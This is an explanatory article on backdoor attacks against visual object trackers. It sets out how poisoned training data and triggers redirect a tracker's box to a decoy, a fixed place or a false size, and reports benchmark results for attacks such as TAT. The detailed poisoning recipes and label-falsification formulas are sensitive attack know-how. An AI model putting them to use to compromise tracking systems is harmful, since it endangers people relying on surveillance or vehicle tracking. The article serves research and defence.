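# Backdoors that redirect a visual tracker to a chosen object, place or box size

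## How a single-object tracker works and how a backdoor gets into it

Visual object tracking means following one object through a video. Someone marks the object with a rectangle in the first frame, and a program called a tracker must then draw a rectangle (its "box") around the same object in every later frame. The object can be anything. Robots, surveillance systems and autonomous vehicles use visual object tracking. Most current trackers are neural networks trained on annotated video, and a person who tampers with that training can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular visual pattern, the trigger, appears.

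Cheng (2023), in *Towards Reliable Visual Object Tracking*, shows such a backdoor at work in a few frames of "Crowds", a clip from a standard test collection in which the target is one pedestrian. Cheng trained the tracker with an attack called TAT, then digitally pasted the trigger into the picture of the target that the tracker starts from and into a patch near the pedestrian. In the first frame, the pedestrian produces the larger area of response in the network, but the patch produces the higher peak, and the box goes to the patch. Over the following frames, the pedestrian moves away from the centre of the area that the tracker examines, and the tracker never returns to its target.

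The tracker therefore lost the pedestrian for the rest of the clip after a single missed frame, because of the loop that trackers of this kind run.

### One step of the loop

Most research on tracker backdoors studies attacks on Siamese trackers. *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking* (Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues, 2016) set out the basic form of this design in a tracker named SiamFC. SiamFC crops the target from the first frame to make a template, computes the template's features once and keeps them fixed. In each new frame, it takes a larger crop, called the search region, centred on the target's last known position.

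The size of both crops depends on the size of the box. For a box of width w and height h, the tracker adds a margin of (w + h)/4 on every side and takes a square of the same area. In pixels of the original frame, the side of the template is then

a = √[(w + (w + h)/2) · (h + (w + h)/2)]

and the side of the search region is 2a. A pedestrian in a box 60 pixels wide and 120 high gives a template about 177 pixels across and a search region about 355 pixels across. The tracker resizes these squares to 127 and 255 pixels. Nothing outside the search region enters the computation at all.

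Both crops now pass through the same network, which is where the word "Siamese" comes from. In *SiamFC++* (2019), a later tracker in the same family, the two branches also share their parameters, so the tracker can compare the template and the search region directly in one feature space. It slides the template's features across those of the search region and computes a similarity at every position, an operation called cross-correlation. This produces the response map, a grid of scores for how likely each position is to be the target's centre. In SiamFC the grid has 17 × 17 cells, and neighbouring cells stand for positions 8 pixels apart.

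Before it picks a winner, the tracker adjusts the map. Objects seldom jump far between two frames, so it mixes in a cosine window, a smooth hump with the value 1 at the centre of the region and values near 0 at the edge. For SiamRPN++, one of the trackers under attack in the thesis, Cheng gives the mixture as

final score = 0.58 × raw score + 0.42 × window value.

Under this formula, a decoy (an object or patch carrying the trigger) needs a higher raw score than the true target to make up for being off-centre. If the target is at the centre and the window has the value c at the decoy's position, the decoy gets the higher final score only if its raw score beats the target's by more than 0.724 × (1 − c), where 0.724 is 0.42 divided by 0.58. Raw scores lie between 0 and 1. At 40 pixels from the centre of the resized search region, the decoy needs a lead of about 0.20. At 50 pixels it needs 0.317,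 and at 80 pixels 0.68, which is hard for a patch to achieve when the real target is in plain view.

The tracker then takes the position with the highest final score. SiamFC converted that position into a displacement and handled changes of size crudely, by trying the search region at five slightly different scales. It could not predict the shape of a box. *High Performance Visual Tracking With Siamese Region Proposal Network* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2018) added this ability by splitting the last stage into a classification branch and a regression branch. Its deeper successor, *SiamRPN++* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019), considers several candidate boxes at each of 25 × 25 positions. For every candidate, the classification branch outputs two numbers (target or background) and the regression branch outputs four, which determine the box's place, width and height. An attacker can therefore corrupt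 either the choice of position or the box predicted there.

In the last step, re-cropping, the tracker centres the next search region on the box it has just predicted and computes the region's size from that box's width and height.

### How one wrong box affects the next frame

Once the box has moved to the patch, the next search region is centered on the patch, with the pedestrian off to one side, so the cosine window now favors the patch. If the patch is 40 pixels from the pedestrian and the scale of the crop stays the same, the patch needed a raw score 0.20 above the pedestrian's to capture the box, but it can keep the box with a score up to 0.20 below. Cheng gives the same explanation for triggers that keep a box after their response has weakened.

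A box of the wrong size changes how much of the next frame the tracker searches. If the regression branch returns a box of 30 × 60 pixels for the 60 × 120 pedestrian, the formula above shrinks the next search region from 355 pixels across to about 177, and anything more than about 90 pixels to the left or right of the centre falls outside it. This happens more slowly in some trackers. SiamFC, for example, moves only 35% of the way towards a new scale in each frame, so a false size would need several frames to take full effect.

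Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *BadTrack*, put a trigger into only some frames of a video. They found that once the trigger is gone, the tracker will probably pick up the target again if the search region around the last prediction still contains it. The loss becomes lasting when the target leaves that region, which for the example pedestrian happens when the box has strayed by roughly 180 pixels horizontally or vertically. A plain Siamese tracker never searches the whole frame, so from then on it can recover only by luck.

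### Transformer trackers

A Siamese tracker extracts features from the template and the search region separately, then compares them. *Joint Feature Learning and Relation Modeling for Tracking* (Ye, Chang and colleagues, 2022) introduced OSTrack, which processes the two together from the start. It cuts both crops into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and feeds all the tokens as one sequence into a transformer. Each layer recomputes every token as a weighted sum over all tokens, with larger weights for more similar ones (self-attention). A search-region token thus combines information from the template, which serves to match the two crops, with information from the rest of the search region, which serves to extract features. This makes a separate cross-correlation step unnecessary. Template tokens also take in information from the search region, so the template's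 features change with every frame even though its image stays the same.

At certain layers, OSTrack also ranks the patches of the search region by their similarity to the patch at the template's centre, keeps the most similar ones and discards the rest as background. A decoy presumably has to pass this step before the tracker can place the box on it.

The loop around the network hardly changes in the newer design. Ye and colleagues specify in their supplement that the search region in the standard version of OSTrack covers 16 times the area of the target's box. For the 60 × 120 pedestrian, this is a square about 340 pixels across, close to the Siamese figure. Huang and colleagues observed the recovery on OSTrack, with search regions centred on the last prediction, so the newer design also has feedback through re-cropping.

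Some trackers don't fit neatly into either description. STARK, which Cheng also tested, extracts features from the two crops separately and then fuses them with transformer layers. DiMP uses features from past frames to update its model of the target as the video runs, whereas SiamFC relies only on the first frame.

### What training does with an annotated box

A tracker learns from videos in which people have drawn the correct box in frame after frame. SiamFC's training set held 4,417 videos and more than two million boxes. The training program takes two frames of the same video, cuts a template from one and a search region from the other, and labels each position in the response map to show whether its score should be high. Bertinetto and colleagues label positions within a set radius of the target's centre +1 and all others −1. For a position with label y and score v, the loss is log(1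 + exp(−yv)), which is small when the score and the label have the same sign. The program averages this loss over the whole map, with weights that keep the many negative positions from dominating the few positive ones.

Trackers that use candidate boxes also need a rule for labelling those boxes during training. The usual rule is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes. In SiamRPN++, as Huang and colleagues describe it, a candidate is a positive example if its IoU with the annotated box exceeds a threshold, and a negative example otherwise. If the template and the search region come from different videos, every candidate is negative. The regression branch learns to reproduce the annotated box.

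Suppose somebody moves the annotated box from a pedestrian to a lamp post. The training program knows the target's location only from the annotation, so it labels positions on the lamp post as positive and those on the pedestrian as negative, and it trains the regression branch to predict the lamp post's width and height. If the program cuts its training crops around the annotated target, as SiamFC's does, the crop moves too. If the false boxes occur only in images with the trigger and the rest of the data is correctly annotated, training pushes the network to track normally without the trigger and respond differently when it is present. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network learns that different response.

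Shifting the target at random during ordinary training helps the attacker, because it teaches the tracker to find targets well off-centre, and a decoy works only if the tracker can do this. Li and colleagues, who built SiamRPN++, found that a deep network trained only on centred targets learns to favour the centre whatever the image contains, and that its response falls to zero near the border. They corrected this by shifting the target by up to 64 pixels during training. Without the shift, the tracker's expected average overlap on the VOT2018 benchmark was a poor 0.14.

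### Triggers and poisoned data

Poisoning means altering some of the samples a network learns from. In the simplest form, the attacker overwrites a few pixels of each chosen image with a trigger, such as a small black-and-white square. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker alters. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of the samples with triggers that covered 1% of the image area.

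Their definition of a successful backdoor is useful well beyond their own attack, which aims only to make the tracker lose its target. It requires the tracker's error to rise by at least a chosen amount when the trigger appears and to stay below a chosen limit when the trigger is absent. The second condition separates a backdoor from plain sabotage and makes the backdoor hard to notice, since the tracker works when tested on clean video.

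Backdoors also differ from adversarial attacks. In an adversarial attack, the attacker does not tamper with training but computes a perturbation against the trained network, usually a new perturbation for each input. A backdoor attacker does the hard work during training and can then use the same trigger on any video.

An attacker who poisons tracking data can alter the images, the boxes or both. Dirty-label poisoning changes both the images and their boxes, as in the lamp post example with a trigger added. Clean-label poisoning changes the images but leaves every box correct.

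An attacker can plant a backdoor even when every box is correct, because the training program treats everything outside the box as a negative example. The clean-label version of BadTrack puts the trigger in the background of the training images, and the tracker learns to treat whatever carries the trigger as background. This is harder to spot than a dirty-label attack when someone inspects a dataset by drawing its boxes over its frames. A dirty-label sample has a box in the wrong place, which a person can see by looking at the right frame. With a clean-label sample, the inspector would have to notice an unexplained pattern somewhere near a correct box.

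### Who is in a position to plant one

Cheng assumes an adversary who fully controls training, can change the data, network structure and loss function, and then hands over the finished model. Li and colleagues assume the same for their few-shot attack, which they say applies when a victim pays an outside platform to do the training or downloads trained weights from an untrusted repository.

Neither situation is unusual. In Cheng's experiments, clean training of SiamRPN++ on two graphics cards took 3.3 hours per epoch (one pass through the training samples), or 66 hours for 20 epochs. Downloading someone else's weights takes minutes. A victim who downloads the weights never sees the training images, so the attacker loses little by using a conspicuous trigger. Good scores on clean video matter much more, because people rely on them when deciding whether to use the model.

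The second threat model, the poison-only attack, restricts the attacker much more, since they supply data but take no part in training. The victim chooses and runs the training program, so the attacker can only alter pixels and boxes in advance, without knowing for certain how the program will crop, scale and shift them. Huang and colleagues work under this restriction. They note that researchers get large datasets from the official website, from a public mirror when the official site is slow or restricted, or from third parties. A poisoned mirror could affect many separate training runs. However, the victim still has the poisoned images and annotations, which anybody can examine for evidence of the attack.

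Results under the first model do not carry over to the second. In TAT, the attacker writes a false peak directly into the labels of the response map and adds terms to the loss. An attacker who only uploads a dataset can do neither, and has to produce a similar effect through the victim's own labelling rule.

### How researchers score a tracker

Two numbers appear in nearly every tracking experiment, and the first is the area under the success curve (AUC). For each threshold between 0 and 1, the curve gives the share of frames in which the IoU of the predicted box and the true box exceeds that threshold. Because IoU also runs from 0 to 1, the AUC equals the average IoU, apart from small errors due to the spacing of the thresholds. Some papers also report the share of frames with an IoU above 0.5, called SR50.

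The other number is precision, the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box lies within 20 pixels of the true centre. A variant, normalised precision, scales the distance by the size of the true box.

The two measures can disagree badly. A box of 30 × 60 pixels centred on the 60 × 120 pedestrian has an IoU of 0.25, yet the frame still counts as a full success for precision. An attack on the size of the box could therefore leave precision unchanged. If the target is very small, say 15 pixels wide, a box of the right size can miss it entirely and still count as a success because the two centres are within 20 pixels of each other. For scale, the clean SiamRPN++ that Cheng trained reached an AUC of 65.1% and a precision of 85.7% on OTB100, and an AUC of 50.1% on LaSOT.

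Four benchmarks supply most of the test videos:

- OTB100 is a classic general collection of 100 videos, from about 100 to about 4,000 frames long.
- UAV123 has 123 videos filmed from uncrewed aircraft.
- LaSOT is a large collection with 280 test videos, and most of its videos run to about 3,000 frames or more.
- GOT-10k has more than 10,000 videos of 563 classes of moving object, and attack papers often test on its validation set of 180 short clips, which average 100 frames.

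## What counts as redirection and what is only losing the target

AUC and precision compare the tracker's predicted box only with the true box, so they can show that an attack moved the prediction off the target but not whether it moved where the attacker wanted.

Suppose a target's true box is 40 by 40 pixels and centred at (100, 100), and an attacker wants the tracker to predict a box of the same size centred at (160, 100). One tracker predicts a 40 by 40 box centred at (30, 170), and another predicts one centred at (158, 100). Both boxes have an IoU of 0 with the true box, and both centres are far outside the 20-pixel limit for precision. The first box also has an IoU of 0 with the intended box, so the first tracker has only lost its target. The second box shares 38 × 40 = 1,520 square pixels with the intended box, out of 1,680 that the two cover together. Its IoU with the intended box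 is therefore about 0.90, and the second tracker counts as redirected.

### The definition

Redirection means the predicted box matches a box the attacker intended. Low overlap with the true target isn't enough, and for some attacks isn't necessary. The attacker must also have fixed the intended box, or a rule for computing it, before the tracker ran. Otherwise one could count any stray box as a success afterwards.

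The match also has to be clearly better than it would have been without the attack, because an unaffected tracker often scores well above 0. If the attacker wants to shift the box by only 10 pixels, a tracker that ignores the trigger and follows the 40-pixel target perfectly has an IoU of 0.6 with the intended box. *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports average IoUs between 0.11 and 0.40 for cleanly trained trackers, measured against the boxes that its combined attacks on position and size were meant to produce. An IoU of 0.40 from a backdoored tracker is therefore evidence of redirection only if a clean tracker's IoU with the same intended boxes is clearly lower.

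The problem is smaller if the true and intended boxes do not overlap. With a threshold of 0.5, no frame can then count as both on target and redirected, because more than half of the predicted box would have to lie inside each of them.

### Four aims

Attackers can want different things from the box, and each aim has its own rule for the intended box.

| Aim | Intended box in each frame | When an unaffected tracker also matches it |
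|---|---|---|
| Follow a decoy | The box around the object with the trigger, wherever it goes | When the decoy overlaps the target |
| Hold a position | The same image coordinates every time | While the target stands still |
| Move along a chosen path | Coordinates set in advance, or a set distance from the target | Where the path runs close to the target |
| Shrink or inflate the box | The true centre, with width and height multiplied by a chosen factor | When the factor is close to 1 |

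Gu and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks on the size of the box, attacks on its trajectory and attacks on both.

The evidence needed depends on the attacker's aim. A test of whether the box stays in place needs a moving target. If the 40-pixel target moves 4 pixels to the right per frame, an unaffected tracker's box still has an IoU of 0.82 with the stationary box after one frame and 0.33 after five, and the two separate completely only after ten. When the attacker wants to change the box's size, the boxes never separate. A tracker that follows the target perfectly already has an IoU of 0.81 with a box 0.9 times as wide and high, so the predicted width and height are more informative than the overlap.

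Following a decoy and moving along a path can also overlap, because the attacker may carry the decoy along the path. They differ in whether anything visible marks where the box should go.

### Boxes that are hard to classify

A tracker following one pedestrian in a crowd may drift onto another in a similar coat. Its box then fits a real object neatly, as it would in a decoy attack. *Saliency-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Visual Trackers*, a paper from the Harbin Institute of Technology, reports that similar-looking background objects are common in tracking scenes and often cause failures. This drift counts as redirection only if the attacker chose the other pedestrian beforehand and the trigger caused the switch. An experimenter can check the cause by running a clean tracker and a backdoored one, each with and without the trigger. If the box ends up on the wrong pedestrian in all four runs,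 the trigger did not cause the switch.

A predicted box can also cover only half the target, as it would at (120, 100) in the example above. Its IoU with the true box is 0.33, which fails the usual threshold of 0.5, but its centre is exactly 20 pixels off, so the frame just passes for precision. It shares only an edge with the intended box at (160, 100), so that IoU is 0. This is poor tracking, shifted towards the attacker's box, but it is neither a complete loss nor a redirection. If the attacker had intended a box at (120, 100), the same prediction would have matched it exactly.

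The third difficulty is about coordinates. The network sees only the search region, so "a fixed region" may mean a fixed place in the crop, and the crop follows the box. For the 40-pixel target, the search region of a Siamese tracker is 160 pixels across. Suppose that the attacker trains the network to put the box 40 image pixels to the right of the crop's centre whenever the trigger is present:

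- In the first frame, the crop is centred at (100, 100) and the box goes to (140, 100).
- The next crop is centred at (140, 100), so the box goes to (180, 100).
- After five frames the box is at (300, 100), 200 pixels from where it started.

The box has stayed in the same place in the crop but moved quickly to the right in the image. To keep the box still in the image, the network has to predict the centre of the crop. A change of size can compound in the same way. If each box is 10% narrower than the previous one, the width falls to 35% of the original after ten frames.

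Redirection therefore has to be measured in image coordinates. Even then, a box that stays still in the image moves across the scene if the camera turns, so image coordinates don't identify a fixed place in the world.

### Target loss and the few-shot backdoor attack

The few-shot backdoor attack (FSBA) by Li, Zhong and colleagues is a good model of target loss, because no intended box appears anywhere in it. Let V be a video, B its true boxes, G(V; t) the same video with the trigger t added, f the backdoored tracker, L a measure of error, and E the average over videos. In symbols, their two conditions for a successful backdoor are

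E[L(f(V), B)] + α ≤ E[L(f(G(V; t)), B)]

and

E[L(f(V), B)] ≤ β.

Here α is the required rise in error and β the limit on clean video. Both conditions measure error against the true boxes B. If the error is 1 − IoU, the predictions at (30, 170) and (158, 100) both have an error of 1, so they meet the α condition equally well. A corresponding definition of redirection would keep the β condition and add a set of intended boxes B*, with the requirement that

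E[L(f(G(V; t)), B*)] ≤ γ

for some γ well below the error that the same tracker has against B* without the trigger.

FSBA's training does not set a destination for the box either. It alternates between ordinary tracking training and a step that pushes the features of an image with the trigger as far as possible from the features of the same image without it. When the trigger is in the template, the comparison with the search region fails.

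It works very well as a way of making a tracker lose its target. Li, Zhong and colleagues pasted the trigger digitally into the test videos, either in the first frame only or in the first 10% of frames. The AUC on OTB100, in percent, was as follows.

| Tracker | Clean training, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger in first frame | Backdoored, trigger in first 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
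| SiamFC | 58.9 | 57.8 | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| SiamRPN++ | 63.2 | 55.7 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| SiamFC++ | 64.1 | 62.7 | 18.8 | 10.7 |

Putting the trigger in the first frame is enough to disrupt a backdoored tracker because that frame supplies the template. The trigger does little harm without the backdoor, lowering the AUC of a cleanly trained SiamFC++ from 64.1% to 59.8% when it appears in the first frame. On the longer videos of LaSOT, the backdoored SiamFC++'s AUC fell from 49.3% without the trigger to 16.4% with it in the first frame and 5.6% with it in the first tenth of the video.

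The backdoor was better hidden in some trackers than in others. SiamRPN++'s AUC fell by 7.5 points on clean OTB100 videos and 10.4 points on LaSOT, which a careful user might notice.

Li, Zhong and colleagues also tried a simpler method that inverts the labels of poisoned samples, making positions on the target negative and all others positive. This severely impaired SiamFC but had little effect on SiamFC++, whose AUC was 60.8% without the trigger and 57.8% with it in the first frame. Inverted labels would be a poor way to teach redirection because they mark almost the whole search region as correct, rather than one place in it.

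In some videos, the attacked tracker's box moved to a completely different object. In others, it grew much larger than the target or shrank. Sometimes the box went to the wrong object and later returned to the target, which Li, Zhong and colleagues attribute to chance events such as the target moving back into the box. A few frames from these videos could easily be mistaken for a decoy attack or an attack on box size, but they are all cases of target loss because nobody had chosen the object or the size.

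BadTrack, the background-trigger attack by Huang and colleagues, has the same aim.

A multi-object tracker finds all the objects of certain kinds in a video and gives each a lasting identity. An object that evades it may have no box at all, whereas a single-object tracker that has lost its target still puts a box somewhere. In *Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking via suppressed feature learning*, Zhang and Lang (2026) poison a small part of the training data with triggers that vary from sample to sample, so that objects carrying a trigger evade tracking. The attack worked both on trackers that detect objects first and link them afterwards and on trackers that do both jointly. Evasion that leaves no box is target loss, because there is nothing to compare with an intended box.

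An attack labelled "targeted" does not necessarily redirect the tracker. *TSBA* (2026), a poison-only attack on single-object trackers, has "Targeted attack" among its keywords, but the result given in its abstract is a large drop in tracking performance, which either redirection or target loss could cause.

### Redirecting a tracker that has no backdoor

Attackers can also redirect a tracker without tampering with its training. Li, Shi and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this most clearly in *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks*. They took a publicly available SiamFC++, left its weights unchanged, and optimised two patterns: a faint overlay for the template and a small translucent patch for the search region. During optimisation, they placed the patch at random within 64 pixels of the target and labelled it as the target, with positive scores on the patch and regression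 values that lead to its edges. The finished patterns work on any video without further computation.

In the tests, the patch moved alongside the real target, with a 2-pixel gap between the two boxes. Li, Shi and colleagues scored each run twice, against the true path ("untargeted attack" in their tables) and against the intended path ("targeted attack"). Without an attack, the average IoU with the true box on the GOT-10k validation videos was 0.760. With various patterns added, it changed as follows.

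| What was added | Average IoU with true box | Average IoU with intended box |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in both places | 0.740 | 0.144 |
| Template overlay only | 0.510 | 0.156 |
| Search-region patch only | 0.714 | 0.160 |
| Both trained patterns | 0.153 | 0.840 |

The template overlay alone reduces overlap with the target by a third, so it would look like a fairly effective attack if measured against the true boxes. But overlap with the intended box is practically the same as with random noise, so the overlay doesn't redirect the tracker. The patch needs the overlay because the real target otherwise keeps its high response. With both, the predicted box follows the patch closely. Results are similar on other benchmarks, where the average IoU with the intended box is 0.759 on OTB100 and 0.691 on LaSOT.

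That attack marks the intended place with a decoy patch, but Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, steered the box without one. They trained a second network to turn the template into a faint perturbation, which they added to every search region of the video. For steering, they prepared 12 such perturbations, each of which draws the box a few cells from the centre of the response map in a different direction. Repeating one perturbation moves the box steadily in one direction, and switching between them produces a curved path. This steering deliberately uses the same crop-coordinate effect.

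Making a tracker lose its target was much easier than steering it. On OTB100, the loss attack reduced the precision of SiamRPN++ from 91% to 8%. An attack meant to move the box 3 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically per frame put its centre within 20 pixels of the intended point in 53.7% of frames. An attack meant to make the box follow the target at a distance of 80 pixels in each direction met the same threshold in 45.6% of frames, and in 39.9% on the drone videos of UAV123. These scores use only the centre of the box, so they don't measure whether its size was right.

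Nakka and Salzmann's loss attack is trained to favour a particular box, 64 by 64 pixels and directly below the target, because promoting a specific wrong box draws the tracker away more effectively than suppressing the right one. But they scored the attack only against the true target, so their results are evidence of loss, not of redirection to that box.

Researchers disagree about whether losing the target or redirecting the tracker is worse. Li, Zhong and colleagues consider escape from tracking the more threatening aim. Nakka and Salzmann argue that a plausible false track is harder to detect, and Li, Shi and colleagues make the same case for realistic wrong paths. Which is worse depends on what the attacker wants. Loss is enough for someone trying to walk past a camera unfollowed, but leading a following vehicle to a particular place requires redirection. Scores on benchmark videos can't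 show whether an operator would notice either one.

### What a backdoor saves and what it costs

Older perturbation attacks were slow. Li, Shi and colleagues describe SPARK as needing heavy iterative computation for every search region. An attack that Nakka and Salzmann used for comparison took an average of 4.7 seconds per OTB100 video, while their own needs 8 milliseconds to make the tracker lose its target and about a tenth of a second to cover all 12 directions for steering it. The universal patterns of 2021 only have to be added to the images. A reusable trigger was once a clear advantage of backdoors, but perturbations can now be reusable too.

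The larger advantage of a backdoor is that it can require less access to the running system. Both perturbation attacks change pixel values inside the tracker's own crops, frame after frame, and Nakka and Salzmann's attack also needs the box's current position to steer it along a path. An attacker with that much control could probably overwrite the tracker's output directly. A backdoor trigger can in principle be a printed pattern that the attacker holds up to the camera, with no computer involved at the time of the attack. Perturbations can also be physical. Li, Shi and colleagues mention an earlier attack with a printed texture that captures the box when the target passes in front of it, though its makers tested it on GOTURN, a lightweight tracker with low accuracy on modern benchmarks.

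Perturbations also depend on the network they were made for. When Li, Shi and colleagues applied their patterns to versions of SiamFC++ with a different feature extractor, the average IoU with the intended box dropped from 0.84 to about 0.33. For other tracker designs, they report only the overlap with the true target, which shows that the patterns still disrupt tracking but not that they redirect it. A backdoor attacker who supplies the weights avoids this problem because every copy of the model responds to the same trigger.

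A backdoor attacker has to act before the system is in use, and the victim has to adopt the tampered data or model. A perturbation attacker can start later and target an untampered model if they have its weights or a close substitute.

The backdoor attacker must also decide in advance what the trigger will do. Nakka and Salzmann can choose a new path for every video by combining their 12 directions differently. An attacker who trains a tracker to follow a decoy keeps much of that freedom, because they can carry the decoy anywhere. An attacker who trains it to halve the box must retrain it to get any other effect.

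## Training a tracker to follow a trigger instead of its target

An attacker who wants a tracker to follow a decoy has to train it both to leave its target and to move to the decoy. *TAT* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work, and chapter 5 of Cheng's thesis from the same year describes the attack's method and results in full. TAT stands for "Targeted backdoor Attacks for voT", where VOT is visual object tracking.

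The attack assumes an adversary with full control of training, and it was tested on SiamRPN++, SiamFC++ and STARK, which are now several years old. Later work assumes less control. Gu and colleagues, for example, redirect trackers using only poisoned data.

### The same trigger in both pictures

A Siamese tracker looks for whatever resembles its template, so a pattern that appears only in the search region has nothing in the template to match. Cheng addresses this with double trigger poisoning, which puts one trigger in the template and another in the search region of a poisoned training sample.

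Each trigger is 64 × 64 pixels, so it covers a quarter of a 127 × 127 pixel template and about 6% of a 255 × 255 pixel search region. During training, the template's trigger goes in the centre, on top of the target. In the tests it goes in the bottom right corner, where it still covers about a quarter of a square target.

The attacker then falsifies the labels. In an ordinary sample, the response map's labels are 1 at positions where a box would overlap the target well and 0 elsewhere. In a sample with both triggers, Cheng replaces the whole map with a new one:

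M̂(x, y) = 1 if (x, y) = (x_m, y_m), and 0 otherwise.

Here (x_m, y_m) is the cell that corresponds to the trigger's position. Training with the new map rewards a high score in that cell and penalises high scores everywhere else, including on the real target, which is still visible in the search region and still present in the template. The tracker therefore learns to respond more strongly to the trigger and less strongly to the target.

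To find the right cell, the attacker converts pixels into map coordinates. For a trigger at horizontal position x_s in the search region,

x_m = round[(x_s − W_t/4) · W_m / (W_s − W_t/2)],

where W_t, W_s and W_m are the widths of the template, the search region and the response map. The vertical formula is the same with heights. It leaves out a margin of a quarter of the template's width on each side of the search region and divides the rest evenly among the cells.

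The thesis gives 255 pixels for the search region. The example below combines this with the standard 127-pixel template and SiamRPN++'s grid of 25 × 25 cells:

- The margin is 127/4 = 31.75 pixels, which leaves 255 − 63.5 = 191.5 pixels for 25 cells, or 7.66 pixels per cell.
- The centre of the search region, at x_s = 127.5, maps to (127.5 − 31.75)/7.66 = 12.5.
- A trigger 40 pixels to the right, at x_s = 167.5, maps to (167.5 − 31.75)/7.66 = 17.7, which rounds to 18.

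The false peak is therefore about five cells from the centre (5.2 before rounding). Rounding can move it by up to half a cell, or about 4 pixels, which matters little for a trigger 64 pixels wide. The margin is almost exactly half the trigger's width, so any trigger that fits inside the search region has a corresponding cell.

The loss for these samples is

L_DTP = α · L_cls(f_cls(T̂, Ŝ), M̂),

where T̂ and Ŝ are the template and search region with their triggers, f_cls is the classification branch, L_cls is its usual loss and α is a weight. Nothing in this formula concerns the width or height of the box. Somebody who moved an annotated box onto a lamp post would give the regression branch a false example as well, but TAT falsifies only the choice of position.

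### Making two faint triggers match

The simplest trigger would be a bold black-and-white square, like the one in BadNets, an early backdoor attack on image classifiers. It is easy for a network to match but also easy for a person to see. Cheng uses a fainter trigger, which a second network, the generator g, produces from the image itself. The attacker crops a small piece from a random place in the template, passes it through the generator and mixes the result with the original piece:

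trigger = (1 − μ) · crop + μ · g(crop).

The attacker pastes the mixture into the template and repeats the procedure with a crop from the search region. The weight μ is 0.2 for SiamRPN++ and SiamFC++ and 0.1 for STARK, so 80% or 90% of each trigger is ordinary image content. The trigger is still visible, which Cheng lists as a limitation.

This makes matching harder. The two triggers come from different crops, so they are different pictures with only a weak pattern in common, and the tracker may extract quite different features from them. A contrastive loss corrects this by pulling the features of the two poisoned pictures together and pushing unrelated ones apart. Let t be the features of a poisoned template, s⁺ those of the poisoned search region that belongs to it, and s⁻ those of a clean search region from another sample, all after a small additional network of two layers has projected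 them into a common space. The loss is

L_NCE = −log[exp(t · s⁺) / (exp(t · s⁺) + exp(t · s⁻))],

where the dots between features are inner products, which grow as the features become more alike. If the template resembles both search regions equally, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the inner product with the poisoned region is larger by 3, the loss falls to about 0.05.

The clean search region is necessary because the network could otherwise bring the poisoned features together by producing nearly the same features for every image. Such a network would match any image with any other and could not track.

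### Keeping the target until the decoy arrives

Training with double triggers alone could teach the tracker to ignore the target completely whenever the template contains a trigger. That would be a problem for an attacker whose decoy appears late in the video, because until then the trigger is only in the template, and the operator would see the tracker fail for no apparent reason.

Single trigger regularisation deals with this case. For some samples, the attacker puts a trigger in the template, leaves the search region clean and keeps the correct labels. The loss is the ordinary tracking loss,

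L_STR = L(f(T̂, S), B_gt),

where S is the clean search region, f the tracker and B_gt the true box. These samples force the tracker to use what remains of the target in the poisoned template.

The complete training loss is

L_total = α · L_DTP + β · L_STR + δ · L_NCE + L_Track,

where L_Track is the normal loss on untouched samples. Cheng sets α and β to 1 and δ to 0.1 for the two Siamese trackers. Two of every 20 training samples are poisoned. In the thesis's pseudocode, one sample of each batch gets both triggers with the false map, another gets only the template trigger, and the contrastive loss uses the clean search region of the latter as its unrelated example. Each step updates the tracker and the generator together.

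The extra work lengthens training. SiamRPN++ took 6.5 hours per epoch, about twice as long as in clean training, and SiamFC++ took 57.3 minutes instead of 45.6.

### How often the box lands on the trigger

In the main test, Cheng digitally pasted triggers into the template and into every frame's search region, where the trigger sat at a random position 40 pixels from the centre. Cheng scored the predicted box against the box around the trigger. This measures redirection because Cheng chose the trigger's position beforehand.

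For comparison, cleanly trained versions of the same trackers received the same treatment. In the table, a "hit" on OTB100 and UAV123 is a frame that passes the 20-pixel precision test against the trigger instead of the target. For LaSOT the table uses normalised precision, and for GOT-10k it counts frames where the IoU with the trigger's box exceeds 0.5. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Tracker | Hits on trigger, clean training | Hits on trigger, TAT | AUC against trigger, TAT | AUC on clean video, clean training → TAT |
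|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | SiamRPN++ | 15.4 | 97.8 | 75.8 | 65.1 → 64.6 |
| OTB100 | SiamFC++ | 18.9 | 99.8 | 56.1 | 66.5 → 66.2 |
| OTB100 | STARK | 0.6 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 65.8 → 64.0 |
| UAV123 | SiamRPN++ | 33.7 | 96.5 | 73.2 | 59.0 → 58.6 |
| UAV123 | SiamFC++ | 17.8 | 98.9 | 53.4 | 61.4 → 61.1 |
| UAV123 | STARK | 0.7 | 99.2 | 89.5 | 63.0 → 62.1 |
| LaSOT | SiamRPN++ | 15.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 → 49.4 |
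| LaSOT | SiamFC++ | 19.3 | 99.9 | 78.3 | 54.2 → 53.0 |
| LaSOT | STARK | 1.4 | 99.9 | 89.3 | 59.3 → 58.5 |
| GOT-10k | SiamRPN++ | 8.1 | 87.5 | 64.9 | 67.4 → 65.6 |
| GOT-10k | SiamFC++ | 2.9 | 98.5 | 89.1 | 74.8 → 74.1 |
| GOT-10k | STARK | 1.1 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 73.2 → 72.9 |

The GOT-10k results are the most convincing evidence of redirection because a hit requires the whole box to match, not just its centre. The share of frames that count as hits rises from 8.1% to 87.5% for SiamRPN++ and from about 1% to 99.3% for STARK.

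Cheng compares the OTB100 figures with a chance level of about 3.1%, which Cheng describes as the probability that the real target is where the trigger is. A rough calculation gives a similar number, since a circle with a radius of 20 pixels covers 3.4% of the 191.5-pixel square that the response map represents. But the cleanly trained trackers are a stricter comparison, because two of them hit the trigger far more often than chance. The clean SiamRPN++ hit it in a third of the frames on UAV123.

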